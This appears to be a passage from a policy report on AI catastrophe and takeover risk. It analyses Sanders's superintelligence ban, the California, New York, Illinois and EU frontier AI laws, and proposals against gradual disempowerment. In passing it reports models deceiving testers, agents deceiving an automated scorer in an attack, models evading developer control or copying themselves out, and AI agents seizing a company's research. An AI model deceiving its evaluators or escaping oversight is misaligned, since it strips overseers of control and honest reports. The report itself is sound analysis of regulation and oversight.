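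Sanders describes more than one scenario. According to Roll Call, he told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and that it endangers democratic institutions and the financial system. The ban addresses his fear of losing control. In June he had also proposed a sovereign wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, to address a separate worry about who will own the wealth that AI creates. He compared the ban to braking, rather than easing off the accelerator, in a car heading for a cliff, and MIRI uses almost the same image.

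The bill, S. 5493, is not law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar is already planning a narrower bill. In November, the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, he wrote "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then called a "skinny bill" on that subject a priority for the new Congress and suggested that some Republicans might support it.

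### Whether anyone could enforce the definition

Neither half of the definition gives officials a test they could use in advance. A model that beats people at 60 of 100 chosen cognitive tasks outperforms them at most tasks, so it is a superintelligence. Swapping 30 of the tasks it wins for tasks it loses, such as running a school or settling a family dispute, would leave the same model with only 30 wins and make it legal. The result also depends on whether the human competitors are average adults or leading specialists. A department could settle such questions by regulation, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could challenge every choice.

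The test of whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity is worse, because only the catastrophe itself would prove conclusively that it could. Evaluators could look for component skills, such as hacking or evading shutdown, but would then have to argue about whether those skills together amount to the forbidden capability.

Enforcement would therefore depend on the computing threshold and the precursor traits. The threshold is the most practical part of the bill because officials can check it before training begins. But like the caps in MIRI's draft treaty, it would soon become outdated, because better algorithms would let developers train equally capable models with too little computing power to trigger the pause, unless the government kept lowering the threshold.

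The precursor traits have the opposite problem. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. One trait is enough for a system to be banned, and the ban extends to possession. Read literally, it would cover systems that AI companies already use and perhaps people who have downloaded a capable open model. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. Reason is a libertarian magazine unsympathetic to new federal departments, but this objection is strong because it rests on the bill's wording.

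The traits are also hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, because models already deceive users in tests. Whether a model "greatly" accelerates research has to be measured, and METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely even though it had access to internal data. A prosecutor would need more precise evidence to send someone to prison.

Someone who thinks that no reliable sign marks the last safe moment could accept all this and still argue that a ban has to catch systems early. That defence is consistent, but it would extend the ban from future machines to many present ones, and the sponsors would have to persuade the public to support that broader ban instead. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, also defines superintelligence, but it uses the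 definition in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. A vague definition does less harm there because a mistake leads to an unnecessary test rather than a criminal charge.

Casar's narrower bill would face the same difficulty. The present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so he would first have to distinguish an AI that builds its successor from the routine use of AI in research. Amodei tries to do this with a waiting period.

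### Why groups with the same fears want different laws

Some of the disagreement is about which measures can pass. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban and called for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had urged Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal to end their competition over AI. He clearly does not think the danger is small. He may doubt that Congress would pass the ban, or that an American ban would work without China. Casar acknowledged hearing the second objection from others.

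Proposals also depend on how far an organisation trusts companies. Voluntary evaluators and disclosure rules rely heavily on developers' good faith. Aguirre says that recent incidents show companies cannot regulate themselves, and Casar argues that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. For them, the natural remedy is to require a company to get a licence before it starts work. But distrust does not always lead to support for a ban. The Center for AI Safety organised the November statement that called Anthropic unsafe, yet its director still prefers deterrence to a moratorium.

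Several people who work at AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill, so the division is not simply between companies and outsiders. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz's job would give him a reason to oppose the bill, so his support is better evidence of sincere fear than a campaigner's would be.

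Coalition politics explains much of FLI's programme for human life. The Declaration's concern for family, faith and community makes sense as a concession to a coalition that includes religious conservatives, since fear of runaway AI would not by itself produce that language. That fear better explains Aguirre's demand to halt recursive self-improvement.

The influence of donors is harder to isolate, because donors tend to fund groups they already agree with. The assessment of ControlAI recommends the group specifically to people who worry about extinction. If such people give to organisations that demand prohibition, those organisations will grow, even if no donor asks for a change in policy. The surviving platforms would then match their supporters' fears more closely than the views of AI experts or the public. FLI is less exposed to this pressure than most because it has its own money from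 a very large cryptocurrency gift that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, made in 2021.

### Whether moderate groups understate their fears

Nate Soares of MIRI has urged people who work on AI policy to say plainly how dangerous they think AI is. He complains that some of them privately expect extinction but talk in public about transparency, fraud or competition with China. A legislator who hears only these milder concerns will reasonably conclude that milder laws are enough. When the same people later ask for drastic measures, they will seem to have changed their minds or hidden their aims.

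Some evidence suggests that people hold back. Amodei admitted that his company's earlier requests reflected what had seemed possible, and ControlAI's success in recruiting British and Canadian lawmakers suggests that frankness does less harm than cautious lobbyists assume. This evidence does not show that moderate groups in general are concealing anything. Encode's work on deepfakes may reflect only concern about deepfakes, and an organisation whose staff disagree about extinction has good reason to campaign on what they all accept.

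Moderates can reply that modest laws build capacity, whatever their supporters privately expect. Officials learn from incident reports what failures look like, testing programmes train inspectors, and whistleblower protections let engineers speak up safely. In the decision model used for the Hugging Face case, these measures all raise r, the chance of an adequate response after a warning.

A ban needs the same capacity. Sanders's bill would stop advanced AI development until a new department was fully staffed, and the department would have to recruit people who can judge whether a model automates research or deceives its testers. Such people would be easier to find after several years of mandatory testing than in the first months of a national pause. The argument is weaker if a takeover could come within a year or two, because the capacity might be built too late. It also fails if legislators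 treat the first modest law as sufficient, and a group that has never told them what it fears will struggle to explain why they should go further.

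## Frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union

Sanders's ban is still before Congress, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws on frontier AI. Unlike campaign groups, which can leave their scenarios vague, legislators have to define the harm precisely enough for a court to decide whether a company broke the law. Their definitions are therefore good evidence of which disasters they had in mind, although they may also have narrowed the definitions to win votes.

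### How four texts define catastrophe

The "critical harms" in SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, included more than harms from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. The final text, archived in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also lists harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A last category, "other grave harms" of comparable severity, could cover unforeseen disasters. The bill set no numerical threshold for mass casualties.

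The same state senator, Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have done one of the following:

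- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act now has almost exactly the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the first version.

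The EU's AI Act has a much broader definition, with no minimum number of victims. A "systemic risk" must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and be able to spread as other companies build on them. It must also have a significant effect on the European market, either because the model is widely used or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

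A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, makes this definition more concrete. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among its possible sources. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to democratic processes. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission that it has another way of complying with the Act.

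| Text | Compute threshold | Size of harm | Single incident? | Listed causes | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million | No | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, comparable harms | Shutdown capability, reasonable care, audits, no unreasonably risky release, reports within 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Yes | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, evasion of control | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
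| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | No fixed number | No | Open-ended, with four risks that signatories always assess | Testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports |

### What the American definitions leave out

The phrase "a single incident" in SB 53 suits a one-time disaster better than harm that accumulates. Suppose a model carries out ten cyberattacks on power companies over a year, each causing $200 million in damage. SB 1047 would have counted the $2 billion total because it covered a "series of cyberattacks". Under SB 53, a developer could argue that these were ten incidents, each far below $1 billion. For the same reason, the definition mostly excludes the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes,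 in which many smaller shocks weaken a society.

SB 53 also leaves out many attacks that people direct. If criminals use a model to help plan a cyberattack on a hospital network and supervise each step, the model has acted with meaningful human oversight. The attack is then not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many patients die, unless the model also evaded someone's control. SB 1047 would have covered a model that provided "precise instructions" for such an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 therefore covers AI misuse mainly when it involves weapons of mass destruction, and otherwise focuses on models that act alone.

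### How the compute thresholds work

Training Grok 4 took about five times as much computation as the American threshold and fifty times as much as the European one. California and New York count later training as well as the first run toward the threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model qualifies as a frontier model.

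Better algorithms gradually weaken both thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today will take less than 10²⁶ in about eight months and less than the EU's threshold in under three years.

These measures differ in how easily officials can change their compute thresholds. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the threshold by regulation each year. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no such risk.

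California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold protects small firms and makes sense if the danger comes from products that millions of people use, but less so if the danger is an AI takeover. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and worked only on superintelligence would not have to publish a safety framework in either state. It would have to report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

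### From a shutdown capability to disclosure

SB 1047's duties would have begun before training. A developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed such a risk. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $50 million.

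SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and protect their models from theft. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model and, about every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law has no shutdown requirement and does not ban risky releases. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, one-fiftieth of the penalty in the example above.

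In effect, SB 53 makes the if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks legally binding, but companies still decide what to promise. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may also make only modest promises in its document for regulators and keep more ambitious ones in a separate, voluntary policy.

The change also affects how quickly someone can stop the harm. A developer with SB 1047's shutdown capability could have halted a dangerous training run if it noticed the danger in time and the model had not already escaped. Disclosure takes longer because someone has to read the documents, recognise the danger and persuade the company or the government to act. It suits dangers that build up over months or years.

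The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests in a statute, but a weaker objection to a general duty of reasonable care, which courts can apply to new technology without a new law.

### Whether lawmakers changed their threat model

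In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, does not address these objections. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test that limits its main duties to fewer developers. Its requirements depend no more than SB 1047's did on the setting in which people use a model. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 far more in the duties it imposes than in what it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan dropped some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions,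 including liability for developers.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to put this advice into law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given Wiener the "green light" to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill.

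The working group's leaders were unsure whether the people who warn of the most extreme risks were right, but wrote that inaction would be very harmful if they were. They also argued that policymakers need not wait to observe a harm before preparing for it. Someone who holds these views could sincerely prefer disclosure, which produces evidence at a modest cost, to a duty of care that might burden companies for no reason. A person can accept this case for preparatory governance without believing that takeover is impossible.

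SB 53's text is further evidence that the fear of losing control survived. Its findings list loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. The law also includes evasion of control among the causes of catastrophe, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not. Developers must describe how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. This risk resembles the scenario that worries Cotra, in which AI agents gain control of a company's research before the company releases the model. The findings also state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", although no section of the law requires them to.

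New York followed a similar course. The Carnegie Endowment described the original RAISE Act as barring the release of models that posed certain risks. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version follows California's law and contains no such ban. Hochul's stated reason was that the duties were unclear, which doesn't suggest that she expected a different disaster.

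Lawmakers thus kept most of their threat model but settled for weaker remedies, and even those met resistance. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The public record does not explain why the definition of harm no longer covers human-directed cyberattacks, so the narrower definition may reflect a change of view as well as a compromise.

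### Three imagined events

Three imagined scenarios show how these definitions would work. In the first, a terrorist with little training uses a frontier model's expert-level advice to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people in a railway station. In the second, a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control but causes no damage. In the third, ministries and courts hand more and more of their decisions to AI over ten years, until few officials can explain or reverse them.

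| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent kills 60 | Report within 72 hours, if 60 deaths are "mass casualties" | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 10 days under the Code |
| Model copies itself, no damage | Report within 72 hours, if the escape clearly raises the risk of critical harm | Report only if the model deceived its developer and other conditions apply | Same as SB 53, but within 72 hours | Report within 5 days under the Code |
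| Decade-long transfer of decisions | Nothing to report | Nothing to report | Nothing to report | Possible subject of a risk assessment, but no clear incident |

All four texts would cover the attack, but the American ones only under certain conditions. The attack would not be a catastrophic risk under California's or New York's law if the terrorist could have found substantially the same advice on an ordinary website. Nor would a bombing planned with the model but carried out with ordinary explosives, because conventional weapons are not on either state's list. Under the EU's rules, a single death that a model caused directly or indirectly can be a serious incident.

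A reporting duty does more to protect people from later attacks than from the first one. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting the state sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care. SB 53 would let the state penalise a developer that broke its own framework or misled the public about the risk, but not one that honestly followed a poor framework.

The self-copying model is a better test of whether a law is designed to address a takeover, because its escape could be the last warning before one. SB 1047 listed the "escape of the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, as a possible safety incident, so the developer would have had to report it. But the bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer still controlled, so the developer might not have been able to stop the escaped ones.

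Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers must report theft of the weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an escape harms nobody, they must report it only if the model used deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that found an unsecured connection to the internet might meet none of these conditions. Both laws include evasion of control in their definition of catastrophe, but the state may not learn of it until people are hurt. An employee who works on these risks could warn the attorney general and would have legal protection if the danger was specific and substantial.

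The European Code handles a model's "self-exfiltration" best. It treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody dies, and requires signatories to send a first report within five days. The Act's preamble also mentions the risk of models copying themselves.

None of the American texts applies to the slow transfer of decisions, because it involves no single incident or crime, and the loss of officials' judgement is not damage to property. California and New York also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and many of these decisions would be federal. The EU's definition could cover the transfer as a risk to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and a developer might have to assess it. But the harm would come mainly from choices ministries made after buying the model, which the developer could do little about. Article 14 of the AI Act separately requires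 human oversight of certain systems in use.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, though employees who work on catastrophic risks can also sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair because the law requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require an independent audit.

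Even the Hugging Face attack may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents' deception was aimed at an automated scorer, which OpenAI could argue is not part of its controls or monitoring. The earlier warning signs at OpenAI were probably even less likely to qualify. The case for requiring a report of the attack would have been stronger under SB 1047, whose broader wording covered a model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

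California is suing OpenAI over the attack for $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum penalty. This suggests that the state is relying at least partly on older laws against deceptive business practices.

New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10 and that they must register by January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

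New York's new oversight office, which developers will fund, made its first full-time hire only in September. Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has broad authority to write rules, so New York may add to its law without passing a new one.

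Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law, which takes effect in 2027, requires AI laboratories to submit their safety practices to an independent audit. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that no other American jurisdiction requires this, and describes the Californian, New York and Illinois laws as an apparently coordinated set. Audits make it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it, but an auditor who checks only compliance may not object to a weak framework.

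In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

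The EU's law comes closest, of those in force, to what someone who fears an AI takeover would want, because officials can act against a model before it harms anyone. But the Commission would have to recognise the danger in time, and an order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop its developer from using it internally in California.

### Federal bills and the override of state laws

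*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so companies that want a single national rule still need Congress to act.

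Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards.

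The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors also want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute with an interest in audit requirements, had criticised the June draft but praised the new bill's narrower override and "strong auditing provisions" in a statement from Capitol Releases.

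The FRONTIER Act is the leading House bill on frontier AI, but it has moved slowly. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Anthropic's leaked bill added a competing proposal in October. Like Sanders's bill, any of these bills that fail to pass in this Congress will have to be reintroduced.

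The value of a federal override depends on the scenario. If AI is an ordinary technology, one national standard saves companies from complying with several versions of the same rule, and Congress can correct its mistakes later. If dangerous agents are 6 to 12 months away, as Amodei and Cotra fear, a three-year override could leave the states unable to respond for the whole period that matters. Someone who expects a takeover might still accept an override in exchange for a strong federal law, because Congress can regulate developers in every state.

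Negotiators of a stricter Senate draft want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, in return for overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Both measures resemble provisions of SB 1047 that California gave up after the veto. Their return within two years supports the view that California's legislators had settled for what could pass in 2025.

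## Proposals to counter gradual disempowerment

If ministries and courts spent ten years handing their decisions to AI, no American frontier law would apply, and the European rules would offer only a weak check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such a slow transfer could end in human extinction, even if no AI plots against anyone and each system does what its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues want to protect people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, but acknowledge that no one knows much about how to do so.

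### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because people influence them, both deliberately and unintentionally. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally because companies and governments need their labour, money and cooperation. For example, shops sell coffee that customers like because customers have money to spend, which they get mainly by working. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than votes and boycotts, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

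AI could end the economy's dependence on human workers. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for their workers, but have few such obligations for software. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes machines even more likely to take those jobs. As wages shrink, households spend less, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

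Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems that write, recommend and converse could sustain one without human followers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing it. People will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs, and those teams could win because they are efficient, even if their output expresses values that people working alone would not have chosen.

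"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025. States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies. Police who sympathise with a crowd can also refuse to fire on it, a risk that a ruler with automated police would not face.

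Losses in one domain make the others harder to defend. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that gain from replacing workers could do the same with far more money. The result might be what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but have less and less say. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

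### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds could help make up for lost wages, but it would also make the state more dependent on company profits. In a hypothetical case, automation doubles a government's revenue from 100 to 200, and most of it then comes from those profits.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people's work and spending | 80 | 10 |
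| Revenue from company profits | 20 | 190 |
| Loss if people produce and spend a quarter less | 20 (20% of revenue) | 2.5 (about 1%) |
| Loss if a tenth of profits moves abroad | 2 (2% of revenue) | 19 (about 10%) |

Before automation, a government that closed universities or provoked a long general strike would have suffered badly. After automation, doing so would hardly affect it, while an AI company that threatened to leave would get its full attention. Citizens would live on payments that the government could cut. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They compare it to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

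The table leaves out elections, which would still let people dismiss a government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so resource wealth need not destroy institutions that are already strong. But a fully automated state would not need its people to work, as Norway still does. Duvenaud adds that citizens would compete with each other for shares of a fixed pot of payments, though he concedes that they could also campaign together for a bigger pot.

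### The paper's own remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible remedies into four categories, beginning with measurement. Statisticians could report AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and the proportion of popular books, films and news that people create. The complexity of new laws could serve as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index.

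The second category of proposals would limit AI's role. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's right to own assets, and tax AI revenue progressively to subsidise human participation. According to the paper, these limits would probably serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value companies must forgo to follow a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts strict limits on its own may fall behind those that do not.

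Other measures would strengthen people's influence directly. The paper suggests faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools. It argues that more democracy would probably not be enough, because a harmful culture could lead voters to support harmful policies.

The last category, aligning whole systems, is research into how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving people once it no longer depends on them. The paper acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

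These remedies only partly fit the common view of gradual threats. They would apply mostly when people use AI, as that view predicts, but the paper also calls for comprehensive regulation and international coordination, which go well beyond incremental change.

### Income, protected jobs and democratic reform

More concrete proposals have followed, though most of their supporters were thinking about unemployment. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) surveys them. An OpenAI white paper describes a public wealth fund that would give everyone a stake in AI companies, and Anthropic has argued for a capital account for every American. Senator Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund has a similar purpose.

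A government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate shares, so ownership is more secure than Amodei's long-term income support. But ownership also depends on the state, which has to enforce property rights. Owners can also miss out on new wealth. Duvenaud points to the English aristocracy, who held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but largely failed to share in its profits. A capital account would therefore have to keep buying into new companies. Duvenaud admits to having no conclusive argument that people would not collect some small income from the machine economy forever.

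AI companies have a commercial reason to like these schemes, which share the gains from automation without slowing it. Workers and their unions have reason to want it slowed, and some have won protections for their jobs. Brookings reports that Illinois passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would do the same for media workers, schoolteachers and truck drivers, and several New York bills would tax companies that replace people, or deny those companies subsidies. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 after a long strike. Few other workers could do the same, because just under 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be unionised.

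Reserving a job for humans can protect workers' income without protecting people's power. A human therapist keeps an income and may give safer care, but a human judge or soldier can refuse an unlawful order. A legislature worried about disempowerment would reserve jobs like judge and soldier first. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, a ban on AI therapists could leave some patients with nobody to talk to, while human judges would cost little more than they do now. Retraining and wealth funds would still be useful in that case. None of these measures would do much against a sudden takeover.

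Democratic reforms aim more directly to preserve human influence. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes two conditions for the legitimate use of AI in a democracy. First, an identifiable human authority must remain responsible for each decision, and the decision must be open enough for people to contest. Second, schools must teach students to use AI without giving up their own judgement. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has a similar aim in demanding that AI never become a legal person.

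*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests testing AI systems the way mathematicians test voting rules. Under some rules, a person can get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. An AI that collects residents' preferences to plan a city's bus routes should not have this flaw. An auditor could test for it by adding one resident's preferences and checking whether that resident ends up worse off. This test addresses whether preferences are counted fairly, but it cannot show whether an AI had already shaped them.

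### RAND's model of who decides

Two papers published in spring 2026 try to make the idea of gradual disempowerment more precise. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a question whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member. The RAND model's three indicators are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

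The model also includes three ways people can lose control. Officials may lose their say in decisions (disenfranchisement), AIs may gain a say (AI enfranchisement), or AIs may choose the options that people vote on (agenda control).

| Panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 3 | 0 |
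| Three people and two AIs | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AIs | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people choosing from an AI's shortlist | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the third panel, people still hold most of the seats, but they can decide without an AI only if all three agree. If an AI replaces one more person, the AIs can decide alone. The last panel has the same numbers as the first, but an AI may have removed every option the panel's members would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

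Auditors would therefore also need other evidence. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. If a benefits office overrides 20% of recommendations one year and 2% a few years later, its staff may be checking recommendations less carefully, or the AI may have improved. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the staff caught.

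At the model's end point, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so we need to know who is in the coalition to tell whether power has been lost to AI. To keep institutions from reaching this point, Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing how new AI systems affect human decision-making and setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that organisations check whether they could return to human decision-making if necessary.

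These checks would cover what companies' capability thresholds miss. They work best for committees, agencies and boards. Markets and cultures don't have seats, so counting coalitions in them requires many more assumptions.

### Sahoo's account of policy myopia

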